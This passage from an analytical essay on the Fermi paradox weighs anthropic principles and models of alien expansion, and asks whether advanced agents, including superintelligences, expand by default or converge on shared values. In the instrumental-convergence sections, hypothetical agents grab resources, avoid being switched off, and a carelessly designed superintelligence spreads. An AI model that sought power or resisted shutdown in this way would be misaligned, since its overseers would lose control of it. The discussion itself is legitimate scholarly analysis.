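Suppose that N could be anything up to 1,000, with the same probability for each factor of ten. Adding up the weights over all abundances gives about 1/f, which is 2 for default expansion and 100 for mixed motives, compared with 1,000 for restraint. With the same starting probabilities as before, restraint ends at 76 percent, mixed motives at 23 percent and default expansion at 1 percent. This is much less extreme than 98 percent. But if N could be as high as a million, restraint would rise above 99.9 percent, so the answer depends heavily on the upper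 limit for N, which nobody knows.

### Whether the filter is ahead

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) drew the best-known conclusion from this kind of reasoning, that under SIA a large part of the Great Filter probably lies ahead of humanity. Her diagram, which Hanson describes in *Very Bad News* on Overcoming Bias, shows three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each world with an early filter, but all three do in the world with a late one. So three of the five planets at our stage have the filter ahead of them, which raises the probability of a late filter from a third to 60 percent. With a thousand planets in each world, it would rise to 99.8 percent.

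The effect can outweigh almost any starting view. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace considers someone who thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is in our future. After applying SIA, that person should be fairly confident of a large future filter. Hanson had favoured SIA partly because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument, but after reading Grace he wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

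*SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains why SIA cancels one argument for doom but produces another. The ordinary argument concerns whether a single civilization has a long or short future. A long future contains more people, which under SIA exactly offsets the smaller chance of being among the earliest. In the filter argument, which compares planets, a late filter means that more of them reach our stage, and nothing offsets that gain.

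Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid the conclusion. Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces the summary of a longer study in which Grace applied three competing principles to the filter. She found that two of them reliably imply a higher risk of extinction than people had thought, while the third, SSA, gives different results for some input values.

Armstrong first accepted Grace's argument, then objected to it. *SIA won't doom you* points out that besides our stage of development, we know the rough ages of the Galaxy and the universe. All arguments about the filter depend on time, so a count of observers like us should include only those who arise at about our date.

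Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, built a model that does include the date. Civilizations like ours appear at random at some rate γ, and a share f of them expand in all directions at speed v. The number that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in space that is still free, is proportional to

γ × e<sup>−γ f v³ s</sup>

where s is a constant for how much space and time earlier civilizations have had. This has the same shape as N × e<sup>−Nf</sup>. Olson and Ord give every order of magnitude of γ the same starting probability over a very wide range and then average over it. The constant s drops out, and what remains is a simple rule. Under SIA, you divide your starting probability for each value of f by f, and your starting probability for each speed by v³.

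Someone evenly split between an expanding share of one half and one of one in a hundred would end up 98 percent sure of the smaller share. The effect on speed is even stronger. In Olson and Ord's example, a person is evenly split between top speeds of 10 percent and 90 percent of light speed. SIA should make that person 99.9 percent sure of the lower speed, because slower expansion leaves room for hundreds of times as many civilizations like ours.

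They then consider a perfect survey that finds no expansionist civilizations. This result would cancel the whole shift in v, because slow expanders would have been easy to see, but it wouldn't change the estimate of f. Finding some expanders wouldn't change that estimate either, because a survey measures how often expanders appear, which is γ multiplied by f. The same rate could come from a few civilizations that mostly expand or from a great many that mostly don't.

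Olson and Ord also split f into two parts, the chance of surviving long enough to expand and the chance of choosing to expand after surviving. Each part shifts towards zero by the same rule. This shift also raises the probability of extinction, so someone who accepts SIA can't take the low value of f as good news about wise and peaceful aliens. If humanity started to expand between galaxies, that would cancel the shift and return f to its starting estimate, but this evidence would come too late to be much use as a warning.

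The same model provides a rough test of SIA. Engineers have already proposed sending small craft to nearby stars at a fifth of the speed of light. If much higher speeds start to look practical, the prediction about v is wrong, and the prediction about f loses its support.

### Models of expansion between galaxies

Researchers have used similar models to estimate how many expansionist civilizations exist, and they reach opposite answers depending on their anthropic assumption and their assumption about f.

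Olson's 2020 model uses SIA and leaves f out of its results, since it estimates only how often expanders appear. If they expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, and the average number visible is 1/v³ − 1. At half the speed of light, we should expect to see about seven. At 80 percent, the chance of seeing any is just under a half. The results hardly depend on how life is distributed through cosmic history or on how uncertain we were at the start. Olson finds that suspicious because it means SIA is supplying an enormous amount of information. He considers SIA the weakest part of his argument and says it wouldn't be a huge surprise if SSA or something else turned out to suit cosmology better.

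The grabby aliens model of Hanson and three co-authors starts from a different puzzle, which is that humans look strangely early. By the hard-steps law, advanced life becomes much more likely as time passes, and small stars live for a very long time. Together these imply that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. The model explains our early arrival with grabby civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change what they occupy and last until they meet another. In the model, they will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline after which no species like ours can arise.

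The model has three inputs, each estimated from evidence about ourselves. The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history, with six as a middle value. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from treating our own date as typical of the dates when such civilizations begin. The fact that we don't see any suggests that they expand at more than half of light speed. With those inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

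If that is right, the silence is not evidence of restraint, because many civilizations expand but are too fast and far away for us to see. The model also tightly limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. Some of them presumably become grabby, and the more quiet ones there are, the smaller the share that can do so. If even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can turn grabby. If one is active there now, and each lasts a million years, the limit is about one in ten million.

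These limits are much tighter than the requirement in the earlier example, where a thousand civilizations could stay silent if about one in 1,400 expanded. In the grabby model, a thousand quiet civilizations over the history of our Galaxy would require that only around one in ten million civilizations become grabby. Expanders from other galaxies could also have reached us, so almost every civilization across a vast region has to stay quiet, not just those in the Milky Way. In a Twitter poll by one of the model's developers, the median estimate of humanity's chance of becoming grabby was about 40 percent.

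Lukas Finnveden used SIA to reach a similar conclusion in 2019. He took Sandberg and colleagues' estimates for the origin of life and intelligence, lowered the estimate for life to be cautious, and assumed travel at 80 percent of light speed. SIA raises the estimated number of civilizations, while the fact that none has reached us lowers it, which leaves a fairly narrow range. He estimated that, on average, other civilizations would already hold 95 percent of the universe within our descendants' reach by the time our descendants arrived.

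Finnveden deliberately left out the possibility that civilizations almost never expand. He acknowledged that SIA gives it a great deal of weight, but he was interested in decisions. If no civilization ever expands, there are far more copies of us making the same choice, but each copy can affect only one planetary system. These two effects roughly cancel, so he thought we should plan as if neither applied. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means his 95 percent figure isn't evidence about whether advanced minds tend to expand.

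Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, runs one model under several assumptions. The model has eight uncertain inputs, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, what share of civilizations expand, and how fast they expand. Cook uses three starting views about how hard it is for intelligent life to arise. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no expansionist civilizations. For anthropic decision theory, the figures show how someone should bet.

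| Assumption | Life fairly easy | Middle view | Life fairly hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Decision theory, caring about total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision theory, caring about average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only civilizations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The choice of assumption affects the answer far more than the biology does. Cook also fails to reproduce the main result of the grabby aliens model. He argues that the model implicitly uses SSA with civilizations that haven't expanded as the reference class. When he uses the same class, he finds that we are probably alone. The disagreement depends largely on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, humans aren't especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain when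 we appeared. Someone who is certain that those planets are habitable should side with Hanson.

Cook's model, like Finnveden's, can't test near-universal restraint, because it assumes that at least one civilization in a hundred expands. SIA makes it more probable that the share of civilizations that expand is near that minimum, and the most likely world in Cook's simulations has a share of about 2.5 percent. If the minimum were one in a million, SIA would favour shares far below one in a hundred. So the finding that expansionist civilizations are almost certainly out there depends on ruling out near-universal restraint from the start.

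### A small update that still matters

Armstrong argues that people exaggerate how many aliens SIA implies. If the probability that a planet has a civilization is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ², taking our own existence into account multiplies the mean by 1 + σ²/μ². For many reasonable priors, that factor is below two. Even in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, the expected number of observers only doubles, because the larger theory already accounted for nearly all of the expected number. Armstrong applied the formula to Sandberg and colleagues' estimates and found that the expected number of civilizations per planet rises about sevenfold.

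He is right about the average, but inferences about motives depend on the probability that civilizations are rare. In the worked example, before anyone looks at the sky, SIA raises the expected number of other civilizations by a factor of only 3.3, from 300 to just under 1,000. But it also cuts the probability of rarity from 70 percent to about 0.2 percent, which turns a weak argument for restraint into a strong one. A small change in the expected population can therefore accompany an enormous change in which theory you should believe, a distinction Armstrong made himself.

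### If most observers like us are simulated

Every count so far has included only civilizations that evolved on planets. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such counts may leave out most observers like us. Either almost all civilizations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their own past, or almost none of those that can run them do so, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation.

An expansionist civilization could simulate a very large number of human lives. Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilization with the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10<sup>29</sup> human lives per second. One second at a hundred-quadrillionth of that capacity would be enough to simulate as many humans as are likely to live before we expand. SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our apparent position, and these include simulated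 observers because they have the same evidence as we do.

Xu argues that this overturns Grace's conclusion. In a universe where every civilization stays at home, nobody collects the resources to run simulations on that scale. SIA now gives the most weight to worlds where expansionist civilizations take over nearly everything, which requires only about one of them in each region a civilization could reach. If each one simulates a trillion observers for every real one in our position, default expansion in the worked example has a weight of at least 200 billion, against 30 for restraint, and the probability of restraint drops from 98 percent to less than one in a billion. Restrained civilizations could narrow the gap by running simulations at home, but they would have far less matter and energy to use.

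Grace's argument applies again if we assume that we are not in a simulation, because then only unsimulated observers count. Someone who thinks that our choices matter much more in an unsimulated world might have good practical reasons to make this assumption. But SIA doesn't support it, since SIA implies that we are almost certainly simulated. And if we are, the simulators chose what we see in the sky, so its emptiness is poor evidence about anyone else's values.

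This argument can put the probability of restraint at 98 percent or almost zero, depending on whether simulated people count as observers, so it isn't a secure basis for conclusions about alien minds. The table lists what the silence implies under each way of reasoning, with the result for the worked example.

| Way of reasoning | Probability of restraint | What the silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating, ignoring our own existence | 13.7% | Mainly makes it more likely that civilizations are rare |
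| SSA, civilizations at our stage, fast expansion | 10% | Nothing, because every civilization in the class sees a silent sky |
| SSA, including people in expansionist civilizations | Over 99.9% | Very little, because our early stage already favours restraint or extinction |
| SIA, without simulations | 98% | Together with our existence, favours any cause that keeps common civilizations quiet |
| Anthropic decision theory | Act as if 98% when totals matter, 10% when averages do | Has no single meaning apart from what you care about |
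| SIA, with simulations | Under one in a billion | Very little, because simulators decide what we see |

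## Testing the claim that advanced agents expand by default

The worked example used an illustrative starting probability of 60 percent for the claim that advanced agents expand by default. A better estimate has to come from arguments about what very capable agents would do. The two main arguments for the claim concern what a single agent has reason to want and which groups end up holding the territory.

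### More resources for almost any goal

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. More computing power would help, so the robot has reason to acquire it, and to do so quickly, because it can use what it gets early for longer and keep others from taking it. Since most resources are in space, the robot also has reason to explore space and reach each region first. It should store copies of its data in many places, because damage is usually local.

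Bostrom argues that even a chess robot might keep collecting resources after it has plenty, because collecting more could take so little effort that even a tiny benefit would justify it. An agent would only need to launch one probe that can copy itself, because the copies would do the remaining collecting. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, or computers to work out how best to run it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, if it had no better use for those resources.

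An impatient agent can still have good reason to expand. It places little value today on what a probe would collect in 100 million years, but it discounts the resources needed to launch the probe then just as heavily, so only the delay between launch and arrival counts against the project. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a 400-year trip to the nearest star reduces the value of what is there to about a fiftieth, but a planetary system is worth far more than fifty small probes.

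*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) proves theorems about this idea. It represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome over another. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose the wider one. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. A civilization that launches one probe that takes few resources can still do nearly everything it could have done by staying home, so launching comes close to meeting the first, weaker condition.

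Most choices aren't so simple, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection from the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few it likes. An easily satisfied civilization might therefore expand or stay home, depending on whether it thinks colonies would protect or endanger it. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less about agents surrounded by rivals. A superintelligence that controls its own planet and sees an empty galaxy is closer to the first situation.

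Expansion can happen without anyone wanting it. Olson points out that even if most alien species had given up worldly gain, a carelessly designed superintelligence could still spread, and that such an accident might be one of the largest visible phenomena in the universe.

### Whoever leaves inherits the territory

The selection argument requires no assumption about what most members of a civilization want. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Suppose a civilization has 100 settlements and only one wants to found more. Every 10,000 years, that settlement and each of its descendants founds one new colony, which inherits the desire to expand. After 100,000 years, there are 1,024 settlements in the expanding line and 99 outside it, so the line has grown from 1 percent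 of all settlements to 91 percent.

Selection can't make expansion the default unless someone is free to leave. Hanson (2008) describes colonists at the edge of a colonization wave who are constrained only by nature and one another, but a strong government could prevent the wave from starting. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines a long struggle between a world government that bans expansion and rebels who try to leave anyway. The ban would put the civilization at a disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, but rulers might not worry much about a meeting that could be a billion years away.

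A ban on expansion would have to be extremely reliable to explain why we see no alien civilizations. Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations, each lasting a million years, whose governments forbid anyone to leave. For an even chance that nobody ever gets out, the average ban would have to fail less than once in 1.4 billion years. A superintelligent government might manage that, but no human institution gives us reason to expect it.

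### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence shows that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Power may be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and they may pursue some power without pursuing that much. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

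Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, most of the resulting agents do best by keeping their options open. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so most of these agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. Anyone who objects that its states are all much alike can no longer predict what an agent will choose from the number of options.

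This is a problem for anyone who argues that a galaxy offers more options than a planet, because a civilization that stays home and fills its computers with virtual worlds has in effect chosen Dreamland, with as many states as its computers can hold. Tarsney's result about wider ranges avoids the problem because it doesn't count options. Launching a probe adds possibilities without ruling out the virtual worlds.

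Thorstad also objects that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had the reversed values, on which robbing her would be good, but their upbringing made that very unlikely. Evolution and engineering would similarly shape alien values, so we can't infer from the theorems what share of civilizations expands. But these processes would differ from planet to planet, and Thorstad gives no reason to think they would all produce agents who stay home.

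His scruples also apply less well to space. An agent that would never rob a bank might still mine an asteroid that belongs to nobody. It could have other reasons to hold back, since instrumental reasoning doesn't always favour expansion. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Colonies would reduce the risk from a disaster at home but might become unpredictable themselves. These objections are good reasons to doubt that most advanced agents expand, but not to believe that fewer than one in a thousand would.

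### Growth that can't last

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum base their doubts about exponential growth on human history. The people of Easter Island probably declined largely because they used up their resources, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, never grew exponentially.

However, filling the Galaxy doesn't require fast growth. Going from one settled star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings. Over ten billion years, that is one doubling every 270 million years, or growth of about 0.00000025 percent a year. An economy growing 1 percent a year grows four million times faster. Ships much slower than Hart's would also be fast enough.

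*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that sustained exponential growth is mathematically impossible because every colonist takes up space. The same paper includes an algorithm for colonizing a galaxy quickly, so this limit does not prevent expansion. A frontier moving outward at a steady speed still reaches every star, although the volume behind it grows only with the cube of time.

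Collapse explains the absence of visible civilizations better than slow growth does. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that a civilization might even collapse after filling the Galaxy, leaving a "graveyard civilization". But colonies many light-years apart wouldn't share a food supply or a climate, so a shortage in one needn't ruin the others. Haqq-Misra and Baum also concede that a civilization could in principle grow fast, spread through the Galaxy, and then live sustainably. Limits on growth could make expansion slower and less common. But expansion would be almost absent only if nearly every civilization collapsed before it sent out any ships, which would make this a theory of early extinction.

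### Losing the wish to expand

Fermi's argument assumes that a civilization that starts expanding will continue, and that its colonies will do the same. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, drops this assumption. In his model, each civilization or colony is either expanding or stagnant. Expanding ones found colonies at a rate g, die out at a rate e<sub>E</sub> and lose interest at a rate c<sub>E</sub>. Stagnant ones die out at a rate e<sub>S</sub> and start expanding again at a rate c<sub>S</sub>. Gros shows that the population won't grow without limit if its net growth rate is negative, which happens when

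g < e<sub>E</sub> + c<sub>E</sub> × e<sub>S</sub>/(e<sub>S</sub> + c<sub>S</sub>)

The last fraction is the chance that a stagnant civilization dies before it starts expanding again. The right-hand side is therefore the rate at which expanders disappear for good, either by dying out or by losing interest in expansion and never regaining it.

Suppose an expanding civilization founds a colony every 10,000 years and never dies out while it is expanding. If loss of interest is permanent, expansion eventually ends as long as the average civilization loses interest within 10,000 years. That limit drops to 5,000 years if half of the stagnant civilizations eventually start expanding again, and to about 900 years if ten out of eleven do. If stagnant civilizations never die, nearly all of them eventually start again, so temporary loss of interest can't end expansion, however often it happens.

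When the condition holds, each colony founds fewer than one lasting successor on average. If that average is 0.9, a civilization that begins to spread ends up with about ten settlements, including its home. Gros allows for a few civilizations that expand forever, but they do little to fill the Galaxy as long as their colonies don't inherit the drive to expand. A civilization that founded a colony every 10,000 years for a billion years would have 100,000 colonies, or one for every million stars.

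Unlike slow growth, this could prevent almost all large-scale expansion even if many civilizations try it. But it has to hold for every line of descent. If one line averages 1.1 successors per colony and passes that tendency on, it has roughly a one in six chance of surviving its early generations. If it survives, it would need only about 270 generations, or 2.7 million years, to produce enough colonies for every star in the Galaxy, ignoring travel time and crowding. Selection favours such lines. Gros's examples of changing motives also come from humans, such as falling birth rates and societies that become unrecognizable within a few thousand years. A superintelligence that protects its goals might not change in that way.

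### Machines without a Darwinian past

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that biological intelligence is usually a brief phase before machines take over. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for competing successfully. Machines that design their own successors did not evolve that way, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and may spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

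Rees and Livio are right that machines needn't inherit our ambitions. But Omohundro's chess robot has no evolutionary past either, and it would still seek resources because they help it win at chess. Machines could also become subject to natural selection, which, according to Nautilus, will act on future beings of any kind if they vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. Machines that copy themselves with small differences meet those conditions. Rees and Livio's argument is therefore most plausible for a civilization run by a single machine that never copies itself.

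They themselves say that machines might prefer zero gravity for building massive artifacts, and they recommend looking for Dyson spheres. They also conclude that we won't be able to understand the motives of such minds. If so, we can't be confident that nearly all of them are contemplative. Their argument removes one reason to expand, which lowers the expected share of expanders but doesn't bring it close to zero.

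### Colonies that drift apart

Distance gives even a single, well-organized mind a reason not to expand. A colony 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for an answer to a question. Over thousands of years its goals may change, and it could become a rival with its own planetary system. Omohundro observes that an agent will usually be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. Bostrom adds that a world-ruling superintelligence might avoid technologies that could threaten its own stability.

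This objection is stronger than it first appears, because agents with completely different final goals, such as making paperclips or writing poetry, could all prefer not to create a powerful neighbour with other plans. Instrumental convergence could then favour restraint over expansion.

Machines can reduce the risk that a colony's goals will change by comparing copies of their files. If each of five copies has an independent one in a million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least three are wrong there is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. This protects well against accidental damage, but not against a mind changing its views because it has learned something. A cautious civilization could also send simple machines that only collect material. Staying home carries a similar risk, since it leaves the stars to aliens whose goals may differ from the civilization's more than any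 colony's would.

Once a civilization has founded colonies, value drift makes continued restraint less likely. If 100 colonies develop independently and each has a 5 percent chance of starting to expand, the chance that none does is 0.6 percent. Fear of drift could therefore explain the absence of visible civilizations only if nearly every civilization feared it enough never to found independent colonies.

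### Expansion too faint to see

Ivliev thinks rational machines would spread, but quietly. He argues that a civilization has reason to send backups elsewhere when pV > c, where p is the chance that some disaster destroys it if it has no backup, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the resources needed to send the backups. His example is a program that sends one small probe a year to the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. A civilization that used 10<sup>16</sup> watts would spend about one part in seven billion of its energy on this. If it valued its survival as highly as its whole energy budget, a one in a billion chance of disaster would justify the program.

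The inequality leaves out any harm the probes might do. If there is a chance q that they eventually produce a rival that destroys the home civilization, the condition becomes roughly pV > c + qV. Because c is so small, the decision depends on whether p is larger than q, that is, whether the backups prevent more disasters than they cause. Ivliev recognizes the danger of uncontrolled copying and expects civilizations to limit it with regular audits and a way to shut the probes down.

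He also argues that it is implausible that every civilization would refuse to expand. Civilizations needn't share values, and a single old one that wanted backups could seed a large region within a few million years. That seems right, but the same reasoning counts against his claim that expansion would be quiet. If civilizations differ enough that some will send probes, some will probably also want the energy of whole stars.

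Any of the probes could also begin to build on a visible scale. Ivliev estimates that if each probe builds two or three more, there could be up to a billion of them. If their risks are independent, each probe's risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion for an even chance that none ever builds on that scale.

If every expanding civilization stayed quiet, expansion could be almost invisible without being any less common. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for why nobody has found even a small probe is that no civilization of this kind arose close enough to reach us. He doesn't use quiet expansion to explain how the Galaxy could be full of old civilizations.

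### Why the silence can't single out the default

How strongly the empty sky counts against the claim that most advanced agents expand depends on how many civilizations have existed. The table gives the chance of seeing no expansion for several numbers of civilizations, assuming that they decide independently and that we would notice any that expanded visibly.

| Other civilizations | Half expand | One in a hundred expands | One in a million expands |
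|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 37% |

The absence of visible alien civilizations can help us tell whether civilizations expand by default or only one in a hundred does, but only if there are a handful of civilizations. With ten, it favours the one-in-a-hundred hypothesis by about 900 to 1.

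The Milky Way is unlikely to have produced between one and 100 civilizations. With the inputs that Sandberg and colleagues use, it has produced at least a thousand if life starts easily. For the total to be between one and 100, the chance of life starting on a suitable planet would have to fall within a particular hundredfold range. Their estimate of that chance is so uncertain that any hundredfold range has less than a 2 percent probability of containing it. If the number of civilizations is outside one to 100, the silence does little to change the odds between expansion by default and mixed motives, as in the worked example.

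If civilizations are common, the silence implies that almost none of them expand visibly. That is much harder to defend than the claim that expansion isn't the default. The arguments from resources and selection leave real doubt about whether most advanced agents would spread, but they make a much better case that at least one in a thousand would. Among a million independent civilizations, that would mean at least a thousand expanding ones.

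## Testing the claim that advanced agents converge on shared values

The estimate of a thousand expanders in a million assumes that civilizations decide independently. If every sufficiently advanced mind reaches the same view of what is worth doing, a million civilizations in effect make one decision, which could be not to expand. The usual objection is that a single species with probes could reach every star (Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). Anyone who explains the silence by shared values therefore has to say why aliens with little else in common would all share them.

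### Mulgan's argument

The philosopher Tim Mulgan, in *The ethics of ET*, gives such a reason. He sorts explanations of the silence into four kinds. Life may be rare, or life may be common and intelligence rare. "Cantian" explanations (from "can't") suppose that intelligent species are common but that something stops all of them from spreading to the stars. "Wontian" explanations (from "won't") suppose that they could spread and choose not to. His argument then goes roughly like this:

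1. Suppose we find life that began independently of life on Earth. Humans have explored so little of the Galaxy that a second case would mean that life is nearly everywhere.
2. The rarity of life then can't explain the silence, so the remaining explanations become more probable.
3. A Wontian explanation works only if the motive is universal, because one species, or even one maverick group, could do something that stays visible for a very long time.
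4. A motive that comes from a species' own biology won't be universal. Objective values could supply a universal one, if every mind that understands the universe well enough to reshape it also discovers those values and acts on them.
5. Finding independent life would therefore make it more probable that objective values exist.

Normative non-naturalism is the view that such values exist. Mulgan calls his solution "Kantian Wontianism" because philosophers associate Immanuel Kant with the idea that knowing universal values is enough to motivate any rational being. He admits the solution is strange and claims only that the discovery would make non-naturalism more probable.

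Finding microbes would leave the rarity of intelligence as good an explanation as before. To estimate how much the discovery would matter, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that life is rare, a 35 percent chance that life is common but intelligence is rare, and a 25 percent chance that civilizations are common. Suppose also that non-naturalism has a 20 percent chance of being true, including a 2 percent chance for the version the argument needs, in which objective values reliably keep advanced minds from expanding visibly. Finally, suppose that if civilizations are common and that version is false, there is a 20 percent chance that something else keeps the sky silent.

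| What we know | Objective values keep advanced minds at home | Other non-naturalist views | Non-naturalism in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| The sky is silent | 2.5% | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| The sky is silent and life is common | 3.0% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| The sky is silent and civilizations are common | 9.3% | 16.7% | 26% |

Mulgan is right that finding independent life would support non-naturalism, but in this example it raises the probability by less than half a percentage point. Learning that civilizations are common raises it more, but only from 20 to 26 percent, because the versions of non-naturalism that don't restrain civilizations from expanding lose some of what the restraining version gains. Someone who accepts SIA already has nearly the probabilities in the last row, since SIA makes common civilizations almost certain under a silent sky.

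Mulgan also thinks that objective values would give Wontians an advantage over Cantians, because Cantians need a barrier that stops every species and have no obvious source for one. This seems wrong. If the laws of physics ruled out starships, they would rule them out for every species, and we have much better evidence that those laws are the same everywhere than we have for any universal motive. The main problem with the Cantian view is that starships look feasible.

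### Whether wisdom has to come before power

Kantian Wontianism also requires that anyone able to reshape a galaxy has already discovered what is valuable. Humans look like a counterexample, since we have radio transmitters and nuclear weapons but don't agree about values. Mulgan replies that brief visibility doesn't matter, because over the age of the universe we would miss nearly all short-lived civilizations. The puzzle is only why nobody has built one that lasts. Building one may require a deeper understanding of the universe, including its values.

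However, a civilization's machines can outlast it. Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying probes, for example, would need no help from home after launch, so they could spread across the Galaxy even if the civilization that sent them died out a century later. The discovery of objective values would therefore have to come before the first self-copying probe, and nothing about building such a probe seems to require ethics. A superintelligent probe might discover those values on the way and stop, but a simple one would keep copying itself.

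Knowing the values would also have to be enough to make an agent act on them. Kantian philosophers usually claim only that people's motives converge insofar as they behave rationally, and they accept that real people fall short. Mulgan's argument requires all agents above some threshold of understanding to behave rationally almost without exception. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly challenges this, because it allows for minds that plan superbly but can't grasp moral facts at all.

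The shared values would have to rule out lasting visibility. Mulgan leaves their content open, but his candidates include a wish to contemplate the universe without interfering, a love of complexity that leads minds to live unobserved at the edge of a black hole, and the nihilist conviction that nothing is worth doing. A wish not to interfere fits the silence much better than nihilism, which is the least convincing of the three. A machine that concluded that nothing is worth doing would also have no reason to stop what it was already doing, and might well continue.

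Even if objective values exist, they would prevent visible expansion only if minds discover them early enough, act on them reliably, and find that they forbid it. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the version of non-naturalism that predicts restraint gets one-eighth of non-naturalism's probability. The one-tenth in the example was probably too high.

### Moral truths that would fill the sky

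Some moral theories imply a duty to expand. Mulgan's example is total utilitarianism, under which aliens should fill the galaxy with happy beings to maximize total welfare.

Because we see no alien civilizations, these three claims can't all be true: civilizations are abundant, advanced minds converge on the moral truth and act on it, and the moral truth calls for using as much of the universe as possible. Each claim has respectable defenders, and some people seem to hold all three.

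Rejecting convergence does little to explain why we see no alien civilizations. If a thousand civilizations each developed their own values, some would almost certainly expand, and we would see signs of them. Unless something else explains the absence, either civilizations are rare or they share values that don't lead them to expand.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, by Daniel Vallstrom, takes the second option. It assumes that old societies or superintelligent AIs probably exist and have developed morally as well as technically. It infers that utilitarianism is probably mistaken, because utilitarian aliens would have colonized the Earth or stepped in to relieve the suffering here.

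The inference is reasonable if its assumptions are true, but it depends heavily on the first, that civilizations are common. Suppose that advanced minds are certain to converge on the moral truth, and that this truth has an even chance of being expansive. If there is a 30 percent chance that civilizations are common, the silence lowers the chance of an expansive moral truth from 50 to 41 percent. If there is a 99 percent chance that they are common, the silence lowers the chance of an expansive truth to 1 percent. A utilitarian who is confident that other minds would reach the same view can therefore treat the silence as evidence that there are few other minds.

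The same question came up in a discussion of *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (Tabarrok 2022), which argues that human extinction would matter less to the total value of the future if aliens were ready to settle the Galaxy in our place. David Mathers commented that humans are more likely than aliens to produce what we count as valuable, because the idea of value in question is ours. Another reader, Arepo, answered that if thinking beings converge on value as they do on mathematics, aliens are as likely as we are to discover it. A third, Linch, thought his sympathy for utilitarianism came at least partly from being an evolved, social animal.

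Arepo compares total utilitarianism to the Pythagorean theorem, but only utilitarianism prescribes actions. A galaxy full of old civilizations that had discovered utilitarianism and acted on it could not look like ours, although a galaxy full of aliens who knew the theorem could. Anyone who thinks utilitarianism is as discoverable as geometry should therefore doubt that there are many old civilizations nearby. That doubt also weakens the hope that somebody else would fill the Galaxy if we didn't.

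Some theories on which people should promote welfare are not expansive in this way. If average welfare is what matters, for example, there is no reason to create a trillion people who are only as happy as everyone else.

### Cooperation and diminishing returns

Vallstrom treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation, and he expects any beings that evolve, including machines, to face similar problems. He doesn't think minds converge by discovering moral facts.

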